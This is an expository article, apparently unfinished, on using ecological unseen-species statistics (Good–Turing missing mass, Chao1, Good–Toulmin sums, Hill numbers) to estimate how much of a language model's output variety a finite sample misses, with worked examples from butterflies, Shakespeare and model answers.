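# Estimating How Much of a Language Model's Behavior a Sample Has Missed

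## Counting kinds of output: coverage, richness and diversity

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a prompt, and a program draws from them, so the same question can get a different answer each time. An evaluator therefore sees only a sample of the model's behavior, whether a hundred answers or a hundred thousand, and must infer from it what the model would have produced if sampled further.

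Ecologists face the same problem when they survey a forest or seabed, because they find some species many times and others once, and miss an unknown number. Since the 1940s, statisticians have developed estimators for what a survey misses, and researchers now apply these and related diversity measures to the outputs of AI systems. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) asked OpenAI's image models for a picture of Vienna in 30 separate sessions per model and treated the landmarks in the pictures as species.

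Such methods could help with two problems. The first is measuring how much variety preference tuning removes from a model's outputs. Preference tuning, commonly done with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model toward outputs that people prefer or that a reward model (a second network that imitates people's ratings) scores highly. Researchers suspect that it causes mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds, compared with those of the base model or a human population. The second problem is estimating what share of a model's behavior is missing from the finite sample of outputs that safety evaluators have read.

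### From answers to counts

An evaluator fixes the prompt or set of prompts and the sampling settings, draws n answers, each in a fresh session, and sorts them into kinds. A kind is a class of outputs that the evaluator treats as the same because they give the same final answer, carry the same meaning or show the same behavior. Each kind corresponds to a species in the statistics. The statistics do not determine where one kind ends and the next begins, and sorting mistakes, such as counting a reworded answer as a new kind, directly affect the estimates.

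The next step is to count the answers of each kind. In a sample of 100 answers, suppose there are 20 kinds. The eight most common kinds account for 30, 18, 12, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 3 answers, four more kinds appear twice each, and the last eight appear once each. A kind that appears exactly once in the sample is a singleton, and one that appears exactly twice is a doubleton. The number of singletons is f1, here 8, and the number of doubletons is f2, here 4. Most of what follows needs only f1, f2, the sample size and the number of kinds observed.

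Richness is the number of kinds of output that the model can produce under the stated conditions, seen or unseen. Coverage is the share of the model's output probability that belongs to kinds already seen. The missing mass is one minus coverage, and it equals the chance that the next answer will be of a kind not yet in the sample.

The estimators assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. Biological field sampling rarely meets this assumption. Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009), in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*, point out that traps, plots and timed surveys collect many organisms together, so the individuals are not independent draws. A model with fixed weights, queried in separate sessions, meets the assumption almost automatically.

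### The chance that the next answer is new

The standard estimate of missing mass goes back to Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it, with credit to Turing, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953). The paper begins with the problem that if a species appears r times in a sample of N, r/N is a poor estimate of its true frequency when r is small. When r = 0, this estimate gives every unseen kind a probability of zero and so implies that the next answer cannot be new, which is implausible for a sample with eight singletons.

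A better estimate comes from shuffling the 100 answers, which is harmless because their order carries no information, and looking at the last one. Its kind is new only if the answer is a singleton, meaning that none of the other 99 answers shares its kind. Eight of the 100 answers are singletons, and each answer is equally likely to end up last, so the chance that the last answer is new is 8 in 100. The chance for the 101st answer should be nearly the same, because its situation is nearly the same. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which puts the missing mass at about f1/n, here 8%, and the coverage at about 92%.

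*On species richness and rarefaction* gives the algebra that confirms the shuffling argument. Suppose a kind has probability p. The chance that it first appears at the nth answer is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and summing this over all kinds gives the chance that the nth answer is of a new kind. The chance that the kind appears exactly once among n answers is n·p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because that appearance can fall in any of n places. Summing this over all kinds gives the expected number of singletons, which is therefore n times the first sum. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. The only approximations are that the observed f1 replaces its expected value, and that an estimate strictly for a sample of n − 1 is used for a sample of n. A refined formula in the same paper, due to Chao and Shen, also uses the doubletons and changes the coverage in the example from 92.0% to 92.1%.

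The first of those approximations can be unreliable when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes a case in which a language model was asked fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers had six distinct meanings. Saudi Arabia came up eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three singletons in fifteen answers give an estimated missing mass of 0.20, very close to the true value, which the paper puts at 0.21. The match is partly luck, since one singleton more or fewer would have made the estimate 0.27 or 0.13.

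Vipulanandan and colleagues call this sensitivity fragility. They propose a correction that pulls the estimate toward one half, more strongly when singletons account for more of the seen probability. Here it moves the estimate from 0.200 to 0.204. On their simulated distributions, the corrected estimator performed about as well as plain Good–Turing for missing mass, so the better remedy for a small sample is to collect more answers. The 100-answer example is less sensitive, but its estimate is still uncertain. If singletons vary roughly as random counts do, the eight could easily have been five or eleven, which would put estimated coverage at 95% or 89%.

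### A lower limit on the number of kinds

Coverage leaves open how many kinds the model has. The usual estimate of richness from the same counts is Chao1, which Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, write as

S + ((n − 1)/n) · f1²/(2·f2)

where S is the number of kinds in the sample. When there are no doubletons, f1(f1 − 1)/2 replaces the last fraction. Anne Chao published the original inequality in 1984, and Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, recount that Colwell and Coddington gave the estimator its name ten years later. In the example the formula gives 20 + 0.99 × 64/8, or 27.9. The model has about 28 kinds, then, of which the sample contains 20.

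The estimate of about 28 kinds is a lower bound, and the shuffle that produced the Good–Turing estimate shows why. The last answer in the shuffled pile turned a singleton into a doubleton if its kind has exactly two answers in the full pile. There are 2·f2 = 8 such answers among the 100, so the chance of this was 8%. The next answer has about the same chance of repeating one of the eight singletons, so each singleton kind has a probability of about 1% on average. The unseen kinds together hold 8% of the probability. If each were as probable as an average singleton, there would be eight of them. The formula f1²/(2·f2) gives this number by dividing the missing mass by the average probability of a singleton. But kinds that 100 answers missed will tend to be rarer than kinds they caught once, and it takes more than eight rarer kinds to make up the 8%.

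The formal proof rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two sums of squares is never less than the square of the sum of the products. Write the expected number of unseen kinds as the sum of (1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected number of singletons is n times the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected number of doubletons is n(n − 1)/2 times the sum of p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻². Each term in the singleton sum is the geometric mean of the matching terms in the other two, so the inequality applies directly, and rearranging it gives

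expected unseen ≥ ((n − 1)/n) · (expected f1)² / (2 · expected f2).

*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-line version for a sample of random size, which drops the factor (n − 1)/n. Both versions of the bound hold for expected counts, but the estimate from a particular sample can be too high, especially because f1 is squared. With four doubletons, five singletons would add about 3 kinds to the total and eleven would add about 15.

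The sample gives almost no information about how far the true number of kinds may lie above the bound. If the model's rare answers consist of 88 kinds, each with a probability of one in a thousand, a hundred answers will on average catch about eight of them once and miss about 80. If they consist of 808 kinds, each with a probability of one in ten thousand, a hundred answers will again catch about eight of them once, but will miss about 800. The missing mass is 8% in both cases. An evaluator with only the 100 answers can hardly tell 80 unseen kinds from 800.

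The same thing happens with real data. Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, took a sample of 26,079 soil bacteria from 2,880 species and constructed three communities that could have produced it, with ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million species. In each, the rare species made up 0.5% of all individuals, and the curve of species found against individuals sampled coincided with the curve from the real sample. More sampling would limit the ambiguity to even rarer species but would not remove it.

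For this reason, Rajaraman and colleagues call the estimation of total richness ill-posed in general. They get around this by assuming that every kind has at least some minimum probability, which caps the number of kinds. This assumption would need some justification for a language model. Unless the sampling settings cut off improbable continuations, the model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so its possible kinds of output may include some that nobody will ever see.

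### Two readings of "the share we missed"

The share of a model's repertoire that the sample missed can mean either of two quantities. In the example, the missed share of occurrences, called the missing mass, is about 8%. The missed share of kinds is at least about 28%, because the sample contains 20 kinds out of about 28 or more. Both figures come from the same 100 answers, and they differ because the missing kinds are numerous but each is rare.

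The gap can become extreme in large samples. One survey that Chao and colleagues reanalyze, a set of estuary trawls, caught 31,637 fish of 70 species, including 14 singletons and five doubletons. The chance that the next fish would belong to a new species was about 0.04%, so coverage was 99.96%. Yet by the Chao1 estimate of 90 species, the trawls had missed at least a fifth of them. Chao and colleagues estimate that finding all the species would take at least another 243,000 fish.

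Even specialists can easily confuse the two readings. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) describes coverage as the proportion of species represented in the sample, and accordingly lists an estimator of richness that divides the observed number of species by 1 − f1/n. In the example, this gives 20/0.92, or 21.7 kinds, which assumes that the sample caught 92% of all kinds. The result would be right if the unseen kinds were on average as probable as the seen ones. But the seen kinds average 4.6% each, and a hundred answers would miss a kind of that probability less than one time in a hundred, so the unseen kinds are probably rarer and the estimate is probably too low. In the paper's own tests on simulated and real data, simple estimators built on singletons also tend to underestimate richness when some species are much rarer than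 others and the sample is small.

The oil question shows that the two estimates can differ widely in accuracy on a language model. Vipulanandan and colleagues modeled the unseen 0.21 of probability as 21 meanings with a probability of 0.01 each. Good–Turing came within 0.01 of the missing mass. The Chao term, f1²/(2·f2), gave 2.25 unseen meanings, compared with the 21 in their model. This was a correct lower bound but of little use in describing what the fifteen answers had missed.

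A sample of decent size gives a good estimate of the share of occurrences it covers, but usually only a bound on the share of kinds. Which one an evaluator needs depends on the purpose. Missing mass, the share of occurrences that belong to unseen kinds, suits deployment, where volume matters. If it is 8%, about 80,000 of the next million answers would be of kinds absent from the sample. Neither figure depends on what the kinds are. If one unseen kind is a set of working instructions for a weapon, with a probability of one in ten thousand, missing it lowers the coverage by a hundredth of a percentage point and the count of kinds by one, the same as missing an equally rare turn of phrase. A rare kind may matter more than all the common ones, and evaluators have to make that judgment without help from these statistics.

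### Diversity as an effective number of kinds

Richness counts a kind that makes up 30% of the answers the same as one that makes up 0.01%. This is a serious defect for detecting mode collapse, because a model can still produce every kind it used to while drawing nearly all its answers from two or three. Hill numbers, named after the ecologist M. O. Hill, address this by giving each kind a weight that depends on how common it is. The Hill number of order q is found by raising each kind's probability to the power q, adding the results, and raising the sum to the power 1/(1 − q). A model with k equally probable kinds has a Hill number of k at every order, so the Hill number of any other model can be read as an effective number of kinds, meaning the number of equally common kinds that would be just as diverse by that measure.

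Order 0 is richness, since any positive probability raised to the power zero is one. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the exponential of Shannon entropy, which is the average surprise of an answer. Order 2 is one divided by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are of the same kind.

Order 2 is the easiest to work out by hand. The 100 answers in the example form 4,950 pairs, and in 713 pairs both answers are of the same kind, so the estimated collision probability is 14.4% and the Hill number of order 2 is 6.9. For order 1, putting the sample proportions into the entropy formula gives 10.1. This method underestimates on average because the sample lacks some of the kinds. Chiu and Chao's estimator, which uses singletons and doubletons to correct for unseen kinds, gives 11.8.

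We can measure completeness at the same orders. In *Quantifying sample completeness and comparing diversities among assemblages*, Chao, Kubota and colleagues (2020) weight each kind by its probability to the power q and define completeness as the fraction of the total weight that belongs to kinds already seen. At order 0 this is the share of kinds seen, and at order 1 it is coverage, so the two readings of "the share we missed" correspond to two orders of the same measure. At order 2 common kinds carry almost all the weight, and nearly every sample looks complete. The table below compares these figures for the example with those for a second, imaginary model that gives twelve kinds of answer with equal probability.

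| Order | Effective number of kinds, from the 100 answers | Completeness of the sample | Model with twelve equal kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 or more | at most 72% | 12 |
| 1 | 11.8 | 92% | 12 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 99.5% | 12 |

The first model is more than twice as diverse as the second at order 0 and equally diverse at order 1. At order 2 it is much less diverse, because almost half its answers come from its two most common kinds. Chiu and Chao state the general rule using a profile, which plots the Hill number against its order. One community is unambiguously more diverse than another only if their profiles do not cross; otherwise, the ranking depends on the order. A model's profiles before and after preference tuning could well cross. If tuning removed the model's rare answers but spread its common ones more evenly, diversity would fall at order 0 and rise at order 2, so a study that reported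 a single order could find either a loss or a gain, depending on the order it used.

Hill numbers of higher order are also easier to estimate from a sample. If the missing 8% of the example were divided among 800 kinds instead of eight, richness would rise from 28 to 820 and the Hill number of order 1 from 11.8 to about 17, while that of order 2 would change by less than one percent. Haegeman and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed a lower and an upper estimate at each order. For the lower estimate, which at order 0 is Chao1, they assumed that unseen species are about as rare as the rarest seen ones. For the upper estimate, they assumed that each unseen species has a single member in the whole community. The two estimates coincide at order 2. In a simulated community of a million species, they nearly coincided at every order above 1, even for samples of only 100 individuals,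 but differed widely below order 1. Richness is harder to bound for a language model than for a patch of soil, because a model has no finite stock of outputs and the upper estimate therefore has no limit.

Chao1 can rank models in the wrong order, in addition to being wrong in absolute terms. Haegeman and colleagues built one community with a twentieth as many species as another, but with far more species of moderate abundance. Chao1's estimate for the poorer community was almost ten times its estimate for the richer one. They recommend orders 1 and 2 for comparisons, which is sensible for mode collapse because collapse mainly concerns how probability is divided among the common answers. The advice is less useful to an evaluator looking for rare behavior, because the orders that a sample estimates well give rare kinds little weight.

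Hill numbers also ignore how different the kinds are from one another. In the Vienna pictures, St. Stephen's Cathedral, the Karlskirche and the State Opera count as three kinds, although two of them are churches. Liu and colleagues therefore also used Leinster and Cobbold's variant, which gives a lower diversity when kinds resemble each other. They found that older image models could produce more diverse pictures than newer ones, though the pictures were worse.

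### Comparing samples of different size

The number of kinds in a sample grows with the sample, so raw counts from samples of different sizes are not comparable. Suppose a second model gives 15 kinds in 50 answers, while the first gave 20 kinds in 100. Rarefaction reduces samples to a common size before comparing them, in this case by calculating how many kinds a random half of the first model's answers would contain on average. Each singleton has a 50% chance of appearing in that half, each doubleton has a chance of about 75%, and the most common kinds are almost certain to appear. These probabilities add up to 14.7 over all 20 kinds, so the two models are about level at 50 answers each.

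Chao and colleagues prefer to compare samples at equal coverage rather than equal size. Fifty answers may include nearly everything a repetitive model does but only a small part of what a varied one does, so a comparison at equal size can understate the difference between them. Rarefaction by coverage cuts each sample back until it accounts for the same share of its own model's output probability, which takes more answers for a more varied model. The slope of the curve of kinds against answers at any sample size is the missing mass at that size, so the curve shows where each sample reaches the chosen coverage.

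The curve can also extend beyond the answers already collected. The extrapolation factor, t, is the number of additional answers divided by the original sample size, so predicting what another 100 answers would add to the first 100 means t = 1. Chao and colleagues extrapolate richness only up to t = 1, which doubles the sample. For Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2, they consider extrapolation to any sample size reliable, provided that the data are not too sparse.

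## Butterflies and Shakespeare's words: how far a sample can predict

This branch of statistics began with the problem of using one sample to predict what the next will contain. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had a table of how many species he had caught once, how many twice, and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) reprints the table for species caught up to fifteen times.

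| Specimens caught | Species | Specimens caught | Species | Specimens caught | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

The question is about the entry for zero specimens, which Corbet could not fill in. Fisher found an answer, and in 1956 Good and G. H. Toulmin improved on it with a formula that uses only the entries that exist. For a second trip as long as the first, it adds the species caught an odd number of times and subtracts those caught an even number of times:

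118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − … − 12 + 6 = 75

So Corbet could expect about 75 new species.

### Where the alternating sum comes from

Suppose that a species turns up λ times on average in a trip like the first. If catches are random, the chance that the first trip misses it is e^(−λ), and the chance that a second trip t times as long catches it is 1 − e^(−tλ). Adding up the product of the two over all species gives the expected number of new ones. As a power series, the second factor is tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − …. Multiplying the ith term by e^(−λ) gives, apart from its sign and the power of t, the chance that the first trip catches the species exactly i times. Added up over all species, these chances are the expected values of f1, f2, f3 and so on, where f3 is the number of species seen three times. The Good–Toulmin estimate is therefore

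t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − t⁴·f4 + …

The derivation holds however common or rare each species is. When t is tiny, only the first term matters, and dividing it by the t·n additional draws gives f1/n, the Good–Turing estimate.

At t = 1 the sum is accurate if the sample contains many kinds. Orlitsky and colleagues show that the variance of its error is at most the expected number of kinds seen plus the expected number of new ones. For Corbet's table, the standard error is therefore at most about 23 species.

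Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating Number of Unseen Species*, applied the method to Shakespeare's vocabulary. His works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Futility Closet's *What Needs More Words?* (2019) reports their prediction that a newly found body of work of the same size would contain about 11,460 new words, with an expected error of less than 150. The first two terms of the sum account for 10,033 of these. Fisher's older model, which assumes a particular shape for the distribution of word frequencies, gave the same figure.

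How many words Shakespeare knew but never used is a harder question, because answering it would require an infinitely large sample. Efron and Thisted could give only a lower bound of about 35,000 words, which they obtained by adding linear programming to the Good–Toulmin theory. The Chao1 term would give a lower bound of about 23,800. Shakespeare used less than half of the words he knew by Efron and Thisted's figure, yet the Good–Turing estimate is that only about 1.6% of the words in a further play would be new. Both figures assume that each word is drawn independently, which poorly describes how a playwright writes.

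With few kinds, the sum can fail even at t = 1. In the earlier example of 100 answers, there were eight singletons, four doubletons and two kinds with three answers each, and the six most common kinds happened to have even counts. The sum is 8 − 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, so it predicts no new kinds in the next 100 answers, even though the next answer alone has about an 8% chance of being new. A sensible prediction would be between five and eight new kinds, depending on whether the unseen 8% of probability belongs to eight kinds or to hundreds. The variance bound allows a standard error of about five kinds here, so an error of this size is not surprising.

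### Beyond a doubled sample

If Corbet had asked about a second trip twice as long as the first, t would have been 2, and the ith term would have been multiplied by 2 to the power i. The last two entries in the table then contribute −196,608 and +196,608. These happen to cancel, and the sum is 8,388 new species, about nineteen times as many as the table contains. Without the last entry, the sum would be −188,220. The number of new species can grow at most in proportion to t, but the terms of the sum grow exponentially with the number of times a species appeared. In the example of 100 answers, the most common kind appeared 30 times, so its term at t = 2 is minus 2 to the power 30, and the sum predicts about minus one billion new kinds.

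The derivation shows that the formula is still right on average at every t, but its variance becomes very large beyond t = 1. Orlitsky and colleagues prove this using two equally likely outcomes. After a few dozen draws, both have almost certainly appeared, so the correct prediction is zero new outcomes, but for t greater than 1 the estimate grows exponentially with the sample size.

Stopping the sum after a few terms does not solve the problem in general, because for some distributions most kinds appear about as often as the cut-off, and the last term then dominates. But the error typically changes sign from one cut-off to the next, so averaging over several cut-offs cancels much of it. Orlitsky and colleagues average over a random cut-off L, which is equivalent to multiplying the ith term by the probability that L is at least i. The early terms keep most of their weight and the late ones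 vanish. This smoothing adds some bias but greatly reduces the variance.

Efron and Thisted had already found one such set of weights using the Euler transform, which often makes an alternating series converge faster. In their version, L is the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t). Researchers used it for decades without a clear rule for choosing k or any proof of how well it worked beyond t = 1, until Orlitsky and colleagues supplied both. They also found a better probability, 2/(2 + t), for which k is half the base-3 logarithm of nt²/(t − 1), rounded up.

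For Corbet's table at t = 2, this means five tosses of a fair coin. The weights of the first five terms are 31/32, 26/32, 16/32, 6/32 and 1/32, and the rest are zero. The sum is then 229 − 241 + 176 − 72 + 29, or 121 new species, which is plausible next to 75 for the shorter trip. For the 100 answers, the estimate with three tosses is 14 − 8 + 2, or 8 new kinds in the next 200 answers, and with Efron and Thisted's coin it is 7.9. The true figure could be from about 7 to 16, again depending on how many kinds share the unseen probability. The KnowSum study later applied smoothed sums of this type to language models.

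### The log n limit

Smoothing lets us predict only a little further. Orlitsky and colleagues score an estimator by its mean squared error under the worst possible distribution, divided by (nt)², the square of the number of additional draws. Always guessing that half of the new draws will be new kinds scores 0.25. The smoothed sum scores about (nt) to the power −log₃(1 + 2/t), apart from a constant factor of at most 6 that approaches 1 as t grows. For 1,000 answers, this is 0.008 at t = 2 but 0.22 at t = 10, hardly better than always guessing half. With 100,000 answers, it is still 0.10 at t = 10.

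No other estimator can do much better. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that any estimator's worst-case error shrinks to zero as n grows only if t grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. They argue that adding the number of kinds already seen to a prediction for a distant enough horizon gives an estimate of total richness, so an estimator that was accurate too far ahead would beat the known limits on estimating richness.

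This scale is crude for a model that mostly repeats itself. A score of 0.01 means a typical error of a tenth of the new draws. If the missing mass is 1%, new kinds will make up at most about 1% of those draws, so the guarantee is almost useless. The actual error will often be much smaller than the worst case, because the variance of the smoothed sum depends on how many different kinds the sample contains.

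Orlitsky and colleagues also tested the smoothed sum against three estimators that ecologists use, Chao–Lee, the abundance-based coverage estimator (ACE) and the jackknife. These estimate the total number of kinds, so they combined each with a formula that converts the total into a prediction for a finite number of new draws. In simulations, they drew 500,000 observations from distributions over a million kinds. Chao–Lee and ACE matched the true curve when all kinds were equally common, as their design would suggest, but the smoothed sum was closer for every other distribution.

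It also did better on three real data sets. *Hamlet* has 31,999 words, of which 4,804 are distinct, and a random fifth of the text was enough to estimate that total accurately, a prediction at t = 4. Using the opening of the play instead of random words gave similar results, although consecutive words are far from independent. The other two data sets were 1,221 bacterial clones from human forearms, with 182 species-level groups, and a sample of a million Americans, with 100,328 different surnames. These tests show that horizons of about four can work for natural distributions, but none had as many rare kinds as a language model might have.

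The two families of estimators disagree partly because they estimate different quantities. For the question about oil producers, which a language model answered fifteen times, Vipulanandan and colleagues also calculated how many new meanings to expect in the next five answers. Their model of the unseen meanings gives 1.03. The Chao term (2.25) and ACE (5.8) are both too high because they estimate all the unseen meanings. The Good–Toulmin sum, with t = 1/3, gives 3/3 − 2/9, or about 0.78. Vipulanandan and colleagues list it as 1.00, which is only the first term, so their finding that a corrected version comes closest should carry little weight.

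*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes what further sampling will yield from what it could ever yield, and recommends different methods for different horizons. Up to t = 1, the plain Good–Toulmin sum is hard to improve on, because its worst-case mean squared error is within a factor of 1 + t of the best achievable. Eriksson also derives prediction intervals for this sum, which had been an open problem. Between t = 1 and roughly log n, Eriksson proposes a new weighted sum whose weights minimize a bound on the error. It has much better guarantees for finite samples than earlier smoothing methods.

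Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the rare kinds, usually a power law in which the number of kinds seen grows as the sample size raised to some power α. Eriksson estimates α as the share of observed kinds that are singletons and predicts S·((1 + t)^α − 1) new kinds, where S is the number already seen. For Shakespeare, α is 0.456, and the formula predicts about 11,700 new words if the sample is doubled, close to Efron and Thisted's 11,460. For additional text a hundred times the size of the original sample, it predicts about 227,000 new words, and the prediction keeps growing with more text. The original sample cannot confirm that the power law holds that far out.

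Eriksson's results also cover samples that arrive in sets, as they do when one transcript shows several behaviors. Behaviors within a transcript are dependent even though the transcripts are independent of each other. The Good–Toulmin sum keeps its rate of accuracy as long as there is a limit on how many kinds of behavior one transcript can contain.

### How accurate the missing mass is

Predicting only the next answer is the easiest case, and there are guarantees for it that hold for any distribution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state one that they derive from work by McAllester and Ortiz (2003). If M is the missing mass and N the sample size, then with probability at least 1 − γ

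|M − f1/N| ≤ 1/N + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/N)

The bound adds three errors. The Good–Turing estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/N. The missing mass varies from sample to sample, which contributes √(ln(4/γ)/N). The number of singletons also varies. Replacing one answer can change f1/N by at most 2/N, which limits this contribution to √2 times the previous one. The last two errors together give the constant 2.42, which is 1 + √2 rounded up.

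Kalai and colleagues apply the bound to training data instead of model outputs. Their singletons are facts that appear once in training. They argue that if a fifth of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The same inequality applies to an evaluator's sample of answers. At 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and the allowed error is as follows.

| Sample size | Error allowed at 95% confidence | Largest root-mean-square error |
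|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 points | 7.8 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 100,000 | 1.6 points | 0.25 points |

With 1,000 answers and ten singletons, the estimated missing mass is 1%, but the guarantee rules out only values above about 17%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 257,000 answers.

The last column comes from *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021), which shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.608/n. The error is largest when all kinds of answer are equally probable and there are slightly more kinds than answers in the sample. Combined with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an error can far exceed its typical size, this bound gives a 95% margin of 11 points for 1,000 answers, which is tighter than 16. The logarithmic bound is better at 99% and above. Skorski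 also gives an approximate formula for the error under a particular distribution, based on the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons. With ten singletons and five doubletons in 1,000 answers, the typical error is about half a point. An evaluator can use this as a working estimate, but it is less safe than the worst-case guarantees because it relies on the same few rare answers as the Good–Turing estimate itself.

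Newer estimators reduce the error only modestly. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that the expected missing mass is almost exactly an alternating sum whose first term is f1/n. Using every term nearly removes the bias but makes the variance too high for practical use. They therefore use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps the best, to search for one with a low estimated error on the given sample. When there were at least as many samples as kinds, the formulas it found beat Good–Turing in over 96% of runs, with a mean squared error about 80% as large. That error is inversely proportional to sample size, so the improvement is about the same as from collecting 25% more answers. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good—Turing*, make a larger improvement on a different task, estimating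 the probability of every kind, but they do not tighten the guarantee on missing mass.

Answers often don't fall into clean groups, because A may resemble B and B resemble C while A and C differ. *The price of similarity in Good-Turing estimation* (2026) therefore replaces kinds with neighborhoods of similar outputs, which may overlap. It bounds the error of an estimator that leaves out each answer in turn and checks whether the rest contain anything similar. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) shows that the missing mass among outputs with a property chosen in advance can be estimated at the same 1/n rate as the total missing mass. An evaluator could therefore estimate the total probability of unseen kinds of harmful answer. But the sampling error does not shrink just because the property is rare in the sample, so a low estimate is weak evidence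 about an event with a probability of one in a million.

*Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) treats the case where the relative probability of each sampled item is known, and replaces the observed number of singletons with its expected value given those probabilities. With some language models, an evaluator can see the full probability of each answer. If each distinct string counts as a kind, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of the distinct answers to get the coverage without estimating it. If kinds are meanings, the total is only a lower bound, because the sample leaves out many wordings of the same meaning.

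### Does a language model have a number of kinds?

Butterflies in Malaya belong to a definite number of species, even if nobody can count them, but a language model may not have a definite number of kinds of output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary, and the standard formula never gives a probability of exactly zero. Apart from numerical rounding, untruncated sampling can therefore produce any string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, there are 10 to the power 500 possible strings. If each string counts as a kind, this number is the model's richness. It depends only on the vocabulary and the length limit, so preference tuning would not change it, however severe the mode collapse.

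A coarser grouping helps only if it has a limited number of groups. Sorting answers into "yes", "no" and "other" gives at most three groups, but sorting them by meaning leaves an open-ended list, since the model has a tiny chance of naming any country, or any invented one, as an oil producer. The Shakespeare figures also depend on a grouping. Efron and Thisted counted every distinct spelling as a word, so "love" and "loves" are two words. Counting by dictionary entry would give a different number of singletons and a different estimate of the words he knew.

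The decoding rule, which determines how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities, also changes the set. Raising or lowering the temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, but every string remains possible at any temperature above zero. Top-p sampling removes strings. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales what is left. Suppose five tokens could come next, with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. With p = 0.9, the program keeps the first three, and any answer that requires one of the other two becomes impossible.

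The 5% discarded at each step compounds over a long answer. If every step lost 5%, a 100-token answer from the untruncated model would have about a 0.6% chance of using only permitted tokens. An evaluator could then reach nearly full coverage of the truncated model and still cover less than 1% of the untruncated model's probability. Many of the lost strings would be rewordings of permitted ones, so the loss of meanings may be much smaller, but an evaluator cannot tell how much smaller from a sample drawn with top-p.

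Truncation can also exaggerate the effect of preference tuning. If tuning changes the five probabilities to 95%, 3%, 1%, 0.7% and 0.3%, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only one token. Richness at this step falls from three to one under top-p, but stays at five without truncation. Part of the apparent loss therefore comes from applying a fixed cut-off to a sharper distribution, though the loss is real for users who get their answers through top-p.

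Richness can be estimated in theory if every string has a minimum probability. Truncation guarantees such a minimum for the strings that remain, but it is far too small to help. With p = 0.9 and a vocabulary of 100,000, a permitted token can have a probability as low as about one in a million, so the guaranteed minimum for a string of 100 tokens is only about 10 to the power −600. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that predicting a finite number of further draws requires no such minimum, because kinds that are improbable enough will almost certainly not appear in those draws either.

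An evaluator can therefore give a meaningful number of kinds for a language model after fixing a grouping, a decoding rule and a horizon. One example is the expected number of distinct meanings in 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. Some applications don't need this number. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) treats the possible answers to a prompt as a potentially infinite set and groups all unsampled answers under one label, "everything else". Its method estimates only the total probability of that label, and stops querying a prompt when another answer would barely reduce that probability.

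The horizon also applies only while the model stays the same. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) study systems that generate candidates, keep the verified ones and retrain on them. For such a system, the Good–Turing estimate describes what one batch from the current version missed, not the valid results that every version so far has missed. An evaluator has a similar problem when the provider updates the model, because the old sample gives little information about the new distribution.

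Even with these problems fixed, a deployment can be too large for the sample to predict. An evaluator who has 1,000 answers and wants to know about the next million needs t = 1,000, which is too far for any smoothed sum. The missing mass still gives an upper limit on the number of new kinds, because each new kind needs at least one answer. If the missing mass is 1%, the million answers will contain at most about 10,000 new kinds on average. They should also contain at least as many new kinds as the Good–Toulmin sum predicts for the next 1,000 answers, which is about five if the sample has ten singletons and five doubletons.

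## What nine models had not yet said: the KnowSum study

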